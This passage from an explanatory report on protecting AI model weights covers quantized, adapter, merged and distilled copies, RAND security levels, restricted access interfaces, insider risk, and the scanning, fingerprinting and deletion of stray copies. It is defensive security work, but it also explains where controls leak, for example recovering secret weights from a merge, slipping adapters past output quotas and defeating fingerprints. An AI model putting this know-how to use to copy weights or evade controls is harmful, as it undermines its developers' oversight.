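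Accounts differ on what the customer received. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish write that Mistral had shared the full model with a few companies, while Mensch mentioned only the quantized version. Both could be right if the customer received the full weights and quantized them itself. In that case, Mistral could not have prevented the leak by limiting how many quantized copies it made, because anyone who can read the full weights can make a quantized copy.

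RAND cites the Mistral leak alongside that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and counts at least one and "arguably two" irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The Mistral case differs from a forgotten checkpoint because someone published the files on purpose. It shows that a reduced copy is enough to leak a model, but a single case can't show that reduced copies leak more often than full ones.

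### How large an adapter is

Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, can change every weight in a model. LoRA leaves the base model's weights as they are and learns a correction to some of its matrices. If a matrix *W* turns *d_in* inputs into *d_out* outputs, LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d_out* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d_in* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, so the two thin matrices contain far fewer numbers than *W*. Together they have

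*r* × (*d_in* + *d_out*)

parameters. (Most versions also multiply *BA* by a fixed constant, which adds nothing to the size.)

For a matrix that is 8,192 wide in both directions, a rank-16 correction has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, compared with about 67 million in the matrix itself. A model with 80 layers and four such matrices in each has 320 corrections, or about 84 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 168 MB, less than an eight-hundredth of the size of the 70-billion-parameter example.

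An adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports adapters of rank 128. At that rank, the adapter in the example would take up about 1.3 GB.

### Adapters on secret and public bases

Someone who takes only the 168 MB adapter for a secret base model has corrections to weights they don't have. The file does reveal part of the architecture, namely the dimensions of the matrices and the number of layers it covers. The adapter becomes much more useful if they also find a copy of the base, even a quantized one, since people commonly run adapters on quantized models. An adapter and a forgotten 4-bit copy of the base on the same workstation should therefore count as a copy of the complete fine-tuned model.

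An adapter may also work on a close relative of its base model. *K2-Horizon* describes adapters that speed up a model by drafting several words at once, which the unmodified model then checks. It reports that these adapters remain useful without retraining after further training has changed the base. This is fairly weak evidence for adapters in general, because a bad draft only wastes time. Still, if a company's secret base is a lightly fine-tuned version of a public model, an adapter made for it may partly work on the public one.

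When the base model is public, anyone can download its 140 GB of weights, and only the adapter is secret. The company should therefore protect the adapter as it would secret weights. Staff may not think of it that way, because a 168 MB file looks like an attachment or a settings file. It also fits easily in a chat message or a shared folder.

An engineer can also add *BA* to *W* and save the result, which many teams do to simplify serving. The saved model takes up the full 140 GB and no longer needs a separate base. If the base is public, anyone with the saved model can subtract the public weights to recover *BA*, apart from rounding errors.

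### What an adapter reveals about its training data

An adapter may also need protection because of its training data, which might include a hospital's patient records or a company's internal documents. Several research groups have tried to recover training data from adapters.

*W2T* (2026) trained adapters on data with known attributes, such as facial features or types of bird, and then trained a simple classifier to predict those attributes from an adapter's weights alone. Several methods gave useful predictions for both. To repeat this, an attacker would need many comparable adapters with known attributes to train the classifier, and making those requires the base model.

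*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) tries to recover only the number of examples in the training set. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) looks for subjects that the maker of an image-generator adapter didn't disclose. The adapter's matrix *A* responds only to inputs that point in certain directions, and the method uses those directions as clues to what the adapter learned.

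Recovering text appears to be harder. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the written instructions behind three adapters trained on a text game about household tasks. The method translated the strongest directions in the adapters' weights into words. Most of the game's command words appeared somewhere at the top of the list for all three adapters, so the words identified the game but did not distinguish one adapter's instructions from another's. The translation also used the base model's output layer, so it would fail on an adapter whose base model was secret.

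An attacker who has the base model can run the fine-tuned model and learn more from its responses. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) combines fifteen membership-inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Each attack scores the record based on the model's response to it, and a score above some threshold is taken to mean that the record was in the data. The paper adapts six attacks to use the base model for comparison. Some records are easy for any model to predict, so an unusual improvement over the base model is more specific evidence that a record was in the fine-tuning data.

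*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes training a second adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes it answer questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?"

These methods can reveal the subject of the training data, and sometimes whether it includes a specific person's record, but none of them rebuilds the training documents from an adapter file alone. The more powerful methods need the base model, so an adapter for a public base model is the most exposed. If the training data was confidential, the adapter should get at least the same protection as the data.

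### Fine-tuned and merged models

A fully fine-tuned model is as large as the original and runs on its own. It usually keeps most of the original's abilities and adds some. Teams tend to give these models new names and treat them as separate projects, so a list of copies of the original may omit them. Ten fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter example take up 1.4 TB, and each would be about as useful to a thief as the original. Losing a version trained without the usual refusals, for instance to test dangerous abilities, may be worse than losing the original.

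Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models to make a single model. The simplest way is to average them. *K2-Horizon* describes a more selective method, used for a 375-billion-parameter model. The developers trained specialist versions for areas such as search, tool use and reasoning, then merged them. For many of the weights, the method averages changes that several specialists share and keeps a change at full strength if only one specialist made it.

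Each specialist is a complete model, which takes up 750 GB at 16 bits. The report lists five areas of specialist training, so one full model for each would total 3.75 TB. The finished model runs without the specialists, but the team may keep them in case it wants to try the merge again. This model is open, so the specialists don't need to be kept secret, but a developer who built a closed model the same way would have five extra copies to protect or delete.

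Mixing a secret model with a public one doesn't hide it. If the merged weights are a plain average of the two, then

secret = 2 × merged − public

and anyone who knows the recipe can recover the secret weights, apart from rounding errors. A merged model therefore needs the protection of the most sensitive model that went into it.

### Distilled models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a well-known set of students from its reasoning model R1. Liu and colleagues explain that it used 800,000 curated samples of R1's output to train existing Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The students acquired some of R1's reasoning skill, but they started from the Qwen and Llama weights and received none of R1's.

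A developer's own staff can distil a model more thoroughly than its customers can, because customers usually see only the text that the model produces. Staff can record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token and train a student model to match all of them, which provides much more information per token. *K2-Horizon* uses this kind of training for its drafting adapters.

The argument for counting students as copies is that companies guard weights because of what a model can do, and a student can do some of the same things. RAND includes "mimicry" of the weights in its scope, along with theft and copying. Volkov and colleagues expect that companies may limit outside queries to prevent distillation. Such limits would achieve little if a company's own staff left good students on unguarded disks. Students can also be very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters takes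 up 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

On the other hand, a student model can't be turned back into its teacher. It is usually weaker, and it may be good only at the kinds of task its training samples covered. The category also has no clear boundary. The training data for *K2-Horizon* includes simulated research work by another developer's model, Kimi K3, and 565,699 dialogues generated with a Qwen model. If training on a model's outputs produces a copy of it, K2-Horizon is a copy of both, and many other recent models would also count as copies. Listing them all would be little help to someone looking for weights outside controlled storage.

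The objections are convincing reasons not to count a student model as a copy of its teacher, since deleting the student does nothing to protect the teacher's weights. They are much less convincing as reasons to leave the student unguarded. The student has abilities of its own, and the company should assess them and protect it accordingly. The teacher's saved outputs need similar care, because anyone who has them can train another student. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens of about four characters each, they would take up only 16 GB.

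Applied to the 70-billion-parameter example, these judgements give the following protections.

| Derivative | Size | Does it need the base? | Suggested protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantized to 8 or 4 bits | 70 GB, or 35 to 39 GB | No | Same as the original |
| Quantized to 3 bits or fewer | About 26 GB or less, before scales | No | Same as the original unless tests show a large loss of ability |
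| Fully fine-tuned model | 140 GB | No | Same as the original, or as its training data if that is more sensitive |
| Merged model | 140 GB | No | Same as the most sensitive model in the merge |
| Adapter on a secret base | 168 MB at rank 16 | Yes | Restricted access, stored apart from the base; at least the protection its training data gets |
| Adapter on a public base | 168 MB at rank 16 | Yes, but anyone can download it | Same as secret weights |
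| Distilled model | Depends on the student; 3 GB for 1.5 billion parameters | No | According to its own abilities |
| Teacher outputs saved for distillation | Perhaps tens of gigabytes | No | Same as the student they could produce |

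## Limiting the number of authorized copies

Quantized and fine-tuned versions of a model generally need the same protection as the original, so every new file adds security work. A company can reduce that work by making fewer copies. RAND recommends this in its 2024 report, with rules that tighten at each security level until almost nobody can read the weights directly.

### Where the weights may be at each level

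| Level | Where the weights may be | How an engineer gets another copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Any of the organization's devices, networks or cloud accounts | Copies the files |
| SL2 | Servers with access control and encryption, never laptops | Copies the files to another such server |
| SL3 | A small number of centrally managed locations | Asks several people, including a senior executive, to approve the copy |
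| SL4 | Isolated setups, from a single server to a whole data centre | As at SL3, and only into another isolated setup |
| SL5 | A network with no outside connections, or special hardware that runs the model but can't output its weights | As at SL3, and only into one of these places |

At SL1, the organization trusts staff to keep sensitive data on its own systems. The researcher in the invented week, who put a 4-bit model on a laptop before a trip, would have broken no rule if the company owned the laptop. SL2 bans that copy because the weights may not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", which seems to exclude ordinary scratch directories as well.

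RAND's summary of SL2 calls for centralizing all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, but the detailed rules are looser. They allow researchers to copy weights to a separate server, and some of these copies may be untracked. Each copy must still meet the SL2 requirements, and the company must prevent or regularly search for copies that don't. A company that did this would comply even with 40 copies on 40 servers.

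At SL3, the number of copies itself becomes a concern. A company may keep separate copies for training, research and production, but researchers need approval to make another. Each approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance, and the company records the copying.

The number of authorized copies can rise again at SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Special hardware would hold the weights inside a tamperproof enclosure and allow only inference (running the model) and fine-tuning. Serving a popular model would take many of these devices, each with its own copy. RAND still considers this far more robust than its other measures, because nobody could read the weights out of a device. RAND knew of no such hardware in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still describes what hardware-enforced protection of weights could achieve.

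A company that serves a model to the public can't keep only one copy of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper about protecting weights in GPU memory, points out that serving often runs on rented accelerators, in shared data centres and at many sites. Each site needs the weights. Counting protected locations is more useful than counting files, because the hundreds of copies in memory at an isolated data centre share most of their risks.

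The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, has drafted a more detailed description of such a location. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls it a weight enclave and confines each one to a single facility. Training, inference and fine-tuning happen inside, and only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there. If a transfer between enclaves is too large for the outbound limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The disks also hold copies of the weights, so someone has to erase them after each delivery.

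### Why other controls depend on centralization

RAND calls centralization a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control. Most of these controls work only within the system where a file is stored. That system can check who opens the file, log each access and withdraw permission later, but it can't do any of this for a copy on another disk. If an engineer has made such a copy, she still has it after the company cancels her access.

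In the invented week, the checkpoint reached shared scratch storage before it reached the controlled store. Everyone else could copy it from there or from one another, so none of their copies would have appeared in the store's log. To prevent this, the training job has to write directly to a protected location. A one-trillion-parameter model that saves 14 TB every 48 minutes needs an average write speed of about 5 GB per second, which is well within what large storage systems can handle.

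Centralization at SL2 does little about insiders. RAND leaves them out of the threat model at that level but describes them as one of its biggest risks. A model's whole development team may have direct access to the weights, and anyone who can read a file can copy it. The rules require a hardware security key to confirm an engineer's identity and a log to record that she opened the weights. But opening them to run a test may look much the same as opening them to make a copy, so the ban on storing weights on laptops depends on people obeying it.

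Someone who is in a hurry or hasn't read the policy can break that rule as easily as a thief can. At SL3, RAND recommends enforcing security policies through software wherever possible. For weights, this means that even authorized users cannot read the files.

### Working on the weights without taking a copy

RAND describes several arrangements that would satisfy this rule at SL3.

Under the most restrictive approach, the security team reviews each function that touches the weights and certifies only those that would be hard to abuse. The team can approve a function that accepts text and returns the model's answer, but not one that returns a single weight by its position, because someone could copy a model with 70 billion weights by calling the function once for each weight. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any loss function and see the resulting loss, since an engineer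 could easily use the results to extract the weights.

A capped-output server gives researchers more freedom. They can upload any code to a machine that holds the weights, but the results leave through a separate connection with a strict data limit. RAND gives example limits of 400 KB per hour for a server or 1 GB per month for a researcher. At 1 GB per month, one person would need almost three years to take out a 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter example model.

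In a sealed room, engineers can do whatever they want with the weights on a machine that has no outside connections. Guards or other security measures keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. This is the most flexible arrangement, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software does not fit any of these arrangements, because it gives users full access to the weights. RAND's detailed designs mainly cover inference and fine-tuning. The table extends the same arrangements to the other tasks that produce copies.

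| Task | Arrangement | What the researcher submits | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Certified functions | Test questions and a scoring method | Answers and scores |
| Debugging a training fault | Capped-output server | Code that replays the fault, with a list of measurements | Loss curves and statistics for each layer |
| Interpretability | Capped-output server or sealed room | Analysis code | Summaries and charts |
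| Quantization | Certified functions | The format, settings and sample texts | Test scores and the new file's name in the store |
| Fine-tuning | Certified functions | Training data and settings | A loss curve and the new model's name in the store |

Evaluation changes the least, because the test software sends questions to a running model and nobody has to convert the weights or stage them on other machines. The exception is research that needs the probability of every possible next token, which produces far more output. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would produce 1.28 TB, about nine times the size of the 140 GB model. That output would also be very useful for distilling the model, so the store should calculate the scores itself and return only those.

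Debugging a fault may require the full 980 GB checkpoint, but the engineer mostly needs measurements from it. Ten statistics for each of 80 layers over 1,000 training steps take up 3.2 MB. Sending them at a steady limit of 400 KB per hour would take eight hours, so a monthly quota that she can use in bursts would suit her better. If she submits jobs instead of holding a copy, she can't pause the program to inspect it, and she has to submit another job for each new question. She also can't take away a memory dump, which engineers commonly use after a crash, because it may contain the weights.

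Interpretability research would probably be hampered most. Researchers in this field try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, and they often don't know what to look for until they have explored the data. The data is also bulky, so the analysis has to stay inside the controlled environment. In a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, one set of activations per layer takes up 1.3 MB for a single token, or 1.3 TB for a million tokens. Under the rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose, code would have to be tested and signed before it could run, so a researcher might wait a day to try a five-minute idea. Teams could avoid some of the delay by developing their methods on a public model and bringing only finished code to the secret one.

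Quantization is easy to move into controlled storage because nobody needs to see the weights. The job reads the 140 GB checkpoint, writes a quantized file of 35 to 39 GB beside it and tests the result. Quantized copies on laptops must be deleted, so researchers who travel need a remote connection or a public model. Engineers who test container images or tune software for speed can often use random numbers instead of real weights, because they only need files of the right size.

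RAND suggests a pair of functions that can let researchers fine-tune a model while its weights stay in controlled storage. The first takes input vectors and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher compares that output with the desired result and calculates gradients, which show how the output should change to reduce the error. The second takes those gradients, works backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. Researchers who want to change the model's architecture will need a more flexible arrangement.

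An output limit protects adapters much less. Five of the 168 MB adapters from the earlier example would fit in one researcher's monthly quota of 1 GB, so the company has to check the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

### How many people need access

For SL3, RAND limits the number of people with each type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code with capped output, up to 50 may work in the sealed room, and up to 20 may make copies. These limits don't apply to people who only use the model through an ordinary inference service.

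The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure the weights without cutting that number aggressively, for example to the "low tens". Others said a cut on that scale was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Nevo estimates that if 50 people can read the full weights, with 98% confidence in each person, the chance of at least one leak is almost two-thirds. At the same confidence, the chance would be 87% with 100 people and 33% with 20, which supports the demand to cut the number of people with access. A cut should also reduce careless copying, since fewer people could make copies. But the tasks in the table involve many teams. If 200 researchers work on a model and only 12 can access the weights, those 12 will spend their time running jobs for the others.

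RAND argues that better interfaces greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. This seems right, because the experts' dispute treats very different kinds of access as the same. The percentages above apply to someone who can copy the files, but not to a researcher whose 1 GB quota prevents her from taking a large model. The case for a limit in the low tens is therefore strong for people who can read or copy the weights, but weak for people who can only run approved jobs on them.

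A small group can also handle the copying. Keeping two approvers on duty at all hours takes 42 eight-hour shifts a week, which nine people can cover at five shifts each. A limit of 20 people leaves room for holidays and illness.

### What the restrictions cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar dispute when they asked experts about protecting the know-how behind AI models. The experts generally didn't deny that strong security was needed or that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular company. The researchers expect this conflict to be sharper for know-how than for weights, because protecting what people know and say restricts more of their daily work.

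There is little public data on how much productivity AI companies lose by working in isolated networks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals from the company that makes the Claude models, describes one attempt to measure this. In May 2026, after initial discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It gave no figure for the loss, and the prototypes didn't include matching physical security. The company said it would soon put inference systems in isolated environments, which is a sensible place to start because the people who use inference don't need to see the weights.

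Statistical offices and health services have long let approved researchers analyse confidential records without downloading them. The researchers work on protected machines in secure research environments, and staff check the results before releasing them. Someone who studies hospital admissions may use the same data for months, but an AI team may change its code many times a day, so a one-day delay for checking would slow the AI team far more. These environments are evidence that people can do useful work without their own copies, but not that AI teams could do so without much delay.

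Delays in approval can also encourage people to keep unofficial copies. If approval takes two hours and expires at the end of the day, an engineer who expects to need the weights again tomorrow can save two hours by copying them now. The analyst at the Department of Veterans Affairs also took data home for convenience. A stricter approval rule alone might not have stopped him, because he could still read and copy the files.

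Combining approvals with interfaces that don't expose the checkpoint files can help limit the number of copies. If approval lets an engineer run a function on the model without giving her the files, she has nothing to copy for later use. The official route also has to be quick. An evaluation service with the model already loaded can be faster than copying the files and finding a free machine, but a service with an overnight queue gives people a reason to bypass it.

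### What developers have published about their controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also restricts where it stores data, and partners that run its models must have equivalent controls, including approval for deployments.

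The published description doesn't specify what an employee can do once the request succeeds. Two-person approval meets RAND's standard only if it leads to an interface that prevents copying. If it gives the employee ordinary read access, she can still make a stray copy, though the company will have a record of her request. The description also omits how many people can request access, so outsiders can't compare the system with the limits of 100, 50 and 20.

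Security standards also differ in which insiders they aim to stop. Anthropic's covers "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It classes anyone who has such access, or can request it, as a "sophisticated" insider and leaves that risk out of scope. Almost everyone in a position to copy the weights for convenience is in the second group. The two-person rule may still restrain them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop a determined one. RAND's SL3 does aim to stop insiders who have access.

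According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers promise to secure their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's report only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. Waiting for that evidence may be too late to prevent copies outside controlled storage, because engineers copy checkpoints during training, before anyone has finished testing the model, and new access rules don't remove existing copies.

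Developers describe these controls more often than outsiders check them. Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its controls and suggested improvements. It also holds general security certifications that required audits. A design review can assess whether the rules make sense, but not whether anyone has an unauthorized copy. The company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so at least some staff or systems didn't follow the standard process.

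Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's reports on catastrophic risk. The first report under that policy includes a section on notable security controls. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used non-public evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to examine what the company had written about automated research. The review is a serious outside check, but on a different subject from the storage of weights.

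A failure in 2026 shows why such checks are worth having. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and ran models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, until an outside tip in April alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the flaw was in a different system from the one that stores them. Even so, Anthropic, whose public access controls are unusually detailed, didn't discover the unauthorized use itself.

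## Finding, tracking and deleting copies

Access restrictions reduce the number of new copies but don't remove existing ones. RAND's SL2 rules let a company either use a mechanism that stops anyone from making a copy that breaks the storage rules or search its network regularly for such copies. RAND doesn't define "regularly" or describe how to search. A company that chooses prevention still needs to search once for copies made before the mechanism was in place.

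Two other SL2 rules make searching easier. The company has to keep all the devices on its network visible and trackable, which gives it a list of places to look. It also has to log every direct interaction with the weights in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. If the log shows that an engineer opened the weights from a particular server, that server's disks are a good place to start.

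### File sizes, names and headers

The easiest way to search is to list every file above a certain size, because the file system already records sizes and nobody has to open the files. File extensions also help, since people use .safetensors and .gguf almost only for models, though .bin and .pt are less specific.

A 1 GB threshold would catch the laptop's 35 GB file and the evaluator's 5 GB files from the invented week, but it would miss a 168 MB adapter. A 100 MB threshold would catch the adapter, but also many videos, datasets and disk images. People also rename files or split them into smaller pieces, and some download caches replace file names with long codes.

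Reading the start of each large file eliminates most false alarms. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, dimensions and number format of each tensor (a block of weights, such as a matrix) (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). Headers are only kilobytes long, so a scanner can quickly check thousands of them and compare the dimensions with those of the company's own models. It can do the same with GGUF files, a common format for quantized models on laptops.

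A header describes the architecture but not the values of the weights, so if the company fine-tuned a public model, the two may have identical headers. The scanner also can't read a header inside a compressed archive, a container image or an encrypted disk. It has to open these first or report that it couldn't.

### Hashes of files and tensors

A cryptographic hash is a short code, often 32 bytes long, that a program computes from a file's entire contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and different files practically never do. The company can hash every file in its controlled store and look elsewhere for files with matching hashes.

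Hashing is slow because the scanner has to read the whole file. At 1 GB per second, hashing would take 140 seconds for the weights of the 70-billion-parameter example and 26 days for a storage system of 2,252 TB. But exact duplicates have the same size, so the scanner can skip any file that isn't the same size as a file in the store.

A file's hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it can't identify a quantized or fine-tuned model. It also fails after resharding, which divides the same weights among a different number of files. In the invented week, the evaluator turned one weights file into 28, and file hashes wouldn't connect any of them to the original.

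Hashing each tensor separately solves this problem if the new files keep the tensors whole. *TensorCAS*, by olamyy, describes a storage system that works this way and reports a test on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. Eight training runs started from the same network, changed only its final layer, and saved ten checkpoints each. The checkpoints took up 3.3 GB as ordinary files, and a tool that compared whole files saved no space. Storing each distinct tensor once reduced the total to 39.7 MB. Tensor hashes can therefore reveal a fine-tuned copy of a model if fine-tuning left most of the layers unchanged.

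When training updated the whole network, almost no tensors stayed identical from one checkpoint to the next, so the company needs to list separate hashes for every checkpoint it wants to find. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the usual converter to GGUF also changes the hashes of some attention matrices in Llama-type models because it reorders their rows, even if it leaves every number unchanged.

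### Comparing the weights themselves

A more tolerant test measures how similar two sets of weights are. If *a* and *b* are the weights at matching positions in two models, then

cosine = Σ *a_i* *b_i* / (√Σ *a_i*² × √Σ *b_i*²)

Identical weights give 1, and unrelated weights give a value close to 0. Rounding and light fine-tuning change each weight only slightly, so the result stays near 1.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, makes this comparison from a sample. For each type of matrix in each layer, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB out of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes over an ordinary internet connection. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its 16-bit parent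 and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines the cosine with other measures, including one from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). That method calculates the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer, rescales the sequence to mean zero and variance one, and correlates it with the same sequence from another model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 and related ones above 0.9. The gap between related and unrelated models is narrower than with the cosine, but the pattern across layers survives long further training.

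They tested modelDNA on real models whose publishers had documented their origins. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the scored test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. These are small numbers. At 95% confidence, 13 correct answers out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%, and 107 comparisons without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to 2.8%. (Both figures treat the cases as independent, although many of the comparisons involve the same models.)

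The scored test also left out two harder cases. One was a model in GPTQ format, which packs 4-bit weights in a way the tool can't unpack. The tool ranked the right parent first but gave no verdict. The other was a 48-layer model that its developers built by extending a 32-layer one, and the tool reported no match. The tool also can't read models stored only as PyTorch .bin files. Quantized files and .bin files are both likely forms for a stray copy, so a person should check any file the tool can't read.

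Bin Adil and Aamir chose a high probability threshold of 0.90 because they consider a false accusation the worst possible error. A company searching its own disks should choose a lower one, because a missed copy may stay on a disk for years, while a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of someone's time. The strongest wrong match in their test scored 0.66, so a threshold of 0.70 would still have produced no false alarms there.

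Other studies broadly agree on which copies are easy to recognize. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models. Three earlier methods gave high similarity scores to models that shared a base. They were much worse at telling models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models, and one did worse than chance. The paper's own measure, which correlates the overall magnitude of the weights layer by layer, separated these groups better. The earlier methods' weakness matters little when searching for copies, because a separately trained 3-billion-parameter sibling isn't a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

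Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, causes more trouble. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), cosine similarity fell almost to zero for pruned versions of Llama 2 7B and dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models. Methods such as REEF, which runs both models on the same inputs and compares their internal activations, are more robust but require GPUs. A company could reserve them for files that remain in doubt after tests that need less computing power.

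Merged models are relatively easy to trace to their parents. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so a sample of the merged model's weights is nearly the same mixture of samples from its parents. Bin Adil and Aamir used this to estimate the proportions in Monarch-7B, a merge of three models. Their estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The calculation requires a list of possible parents, which a company looking for its own models already has.

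Comparing weights cannot detect a distilled model, because the student shares no weights with its teacher. Someone can also defeat the cosine test by rearranging a model's weights. Staff who copy a checkpoint for convenience have no reason to do that. If the scanner misses their copies, it is more likely because it never read the disk they are on, such as a laptop that was switched off or an external drive in a drawer.

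An organization can find some of these copies by asking its staff. RAND recommends making it easy for staff to report lost devices without blame. The same policy would suit stray copies, because an engineer who expects a reprimand for an old checkpoint on her workstation will probably not report it.

### A registry of copies

A scan shows where the files are but not which ones people still need. A registry can provide this information if it contains an entry for every authorized copy. Each entry should record the files' hashes and fingerprints, along with:

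- the parent, which is the checkpoint or model that the copy came from
- the purpose, in enough detail to tell when the work is finished
- the owner, and a team that takes over if the owner leaves
- the location
- the expiry date

When the company decides to withdraw or restrict a model, it can use the parent field to find every quantized or fine-tuned version. A purpose such as "replay Tuesday's loss jump" is much more useful than "research", because somebody can check whether the engineer has explained the jump. The expiry date gives an end point to work that has no natural one. If the engineer needs more time, she can renew the entry and give a reason.

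The software could remove access to the copy on the expiry date and delete it a week later. If a job depends on the files, it will fail while the company can still restore access.

The registry will be incomplete if it relies on people to fill it in. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent but doesn't require it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a study that found no documented parentage for more than 60% of the models there. The tool that makes authorized copies should therefore create the registry entry itself. Copies made with ordinary commands still won't appear, so the company has to compare the registry with regular scans.

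### A worked reconciliation

Suppose the company in the invented week has such a registry and scans its systems on Sunday. The registry has five entries for Monday's checkpoint. Four cover the controlled store, its backup, the training directory and the engineer's scratch directory, with 65 files each. The fifth covers the evaluator's 28 converted files in the project directory, so the registry lists 288 files for the checkpoint.

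The scanner finds 20,000 files larger than 100 MB. After unpacking the container images, it finds that 374 of the files have a model header or a hash in the registry. Of these, 260 are in the locations listed in the registry. Someone has to decide what to do with the other 114.

| Where the scanner finds them | Files | How the company identifies them | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disk of the crashed machine | 28 | Hashes match the evaluator's converted files | Delete, because the evaluation has ended |
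| Cache on the workstation | 28 | Hashes match the converted files | Give the colleague access to the evaluation service, then delete |
| Container image | 28 | Hashes match the converted files | Rebuild the image without weights; delete the old versions and any downloaded copies |
| Laptop | 1 | No hash matches, but the cosine with the original is 0.998 | Delete, because SL2 bans weights on laptops |
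| Shared folder | 1 | The header describes an adapter that fits the secret base | Move to restricted storage and register with an owner and expiry date |
| Another user's cache | 28 | The dimensions match the secret model, but the cosine is close to 0 | Keep, because it is a public model |

The first four decisions remove 455 GB. These are the copies that scratch purges and snapshot expiry would have left in place.

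The registry also lists 28 files in the project directory that the scanner can't find, because the evaluator deleted them on Saturday. Their data is still in a snapshot, so the company should keep the entry open until the snapshot expires or an administrator deletes it.

The 260 matching files may also break the rules, since a match shows only that the registry has an entry for the copy. The two scratch copies still break the SL2 rules if the scratch system lacks encryption or proper access control.

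The company also has to be careful about deleting unmatched files automatically, because a file that is an hour old may belong to a job that hasn't registered it yet. olamyy's system has the same problem when it looks for stored data that no checkpoint uses, so it deletes that data only after 24 hours.

### Deleting the data as well as the file

Ordinary deletion removes a file's name and marks its space as free, but the data remains until the system overwrites it. To remove a checkpoint completely, an administrator also has to delete any snapshots and backups of it, or wait for them to expire.

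The current American guidance on removing data from storage devices is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. In their public draft from July, its authors, Chandramouli and Hibbard, describe three methods:

- Clearing overwrites or resets all the storage that a user can reach, which prevents simple recovery.
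- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but usually leaves the device usable.
- Destroying makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unusable.

Overwriting doesn't work reliably on solid-state drives. These drives spread writes over many memory cells to wear them evenly, so new data for a file may go to different cells from the old data. They also have spare capacity that users can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user sees 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold three 4-bit copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. Repeated overwriting, which some people used to do up to 39 times, adds very little protection, and the draft recommends purging or destroying instead.

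A purge usually applies to a whole drive. This works for the crashed machine in the example, because the company can erase its entire disk, but not for shared storage that also holds other people's work. The draft's preferred approach is to erase the whole device where possible, because it is hard to verify that no data has spread beyond the part that was erased. A company that rents cloud storage generally has no access to the physical drives. SNIA's *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from a storage industry association, listed an IEEE standard on erasing data in cloud and virtual storage as still in development.

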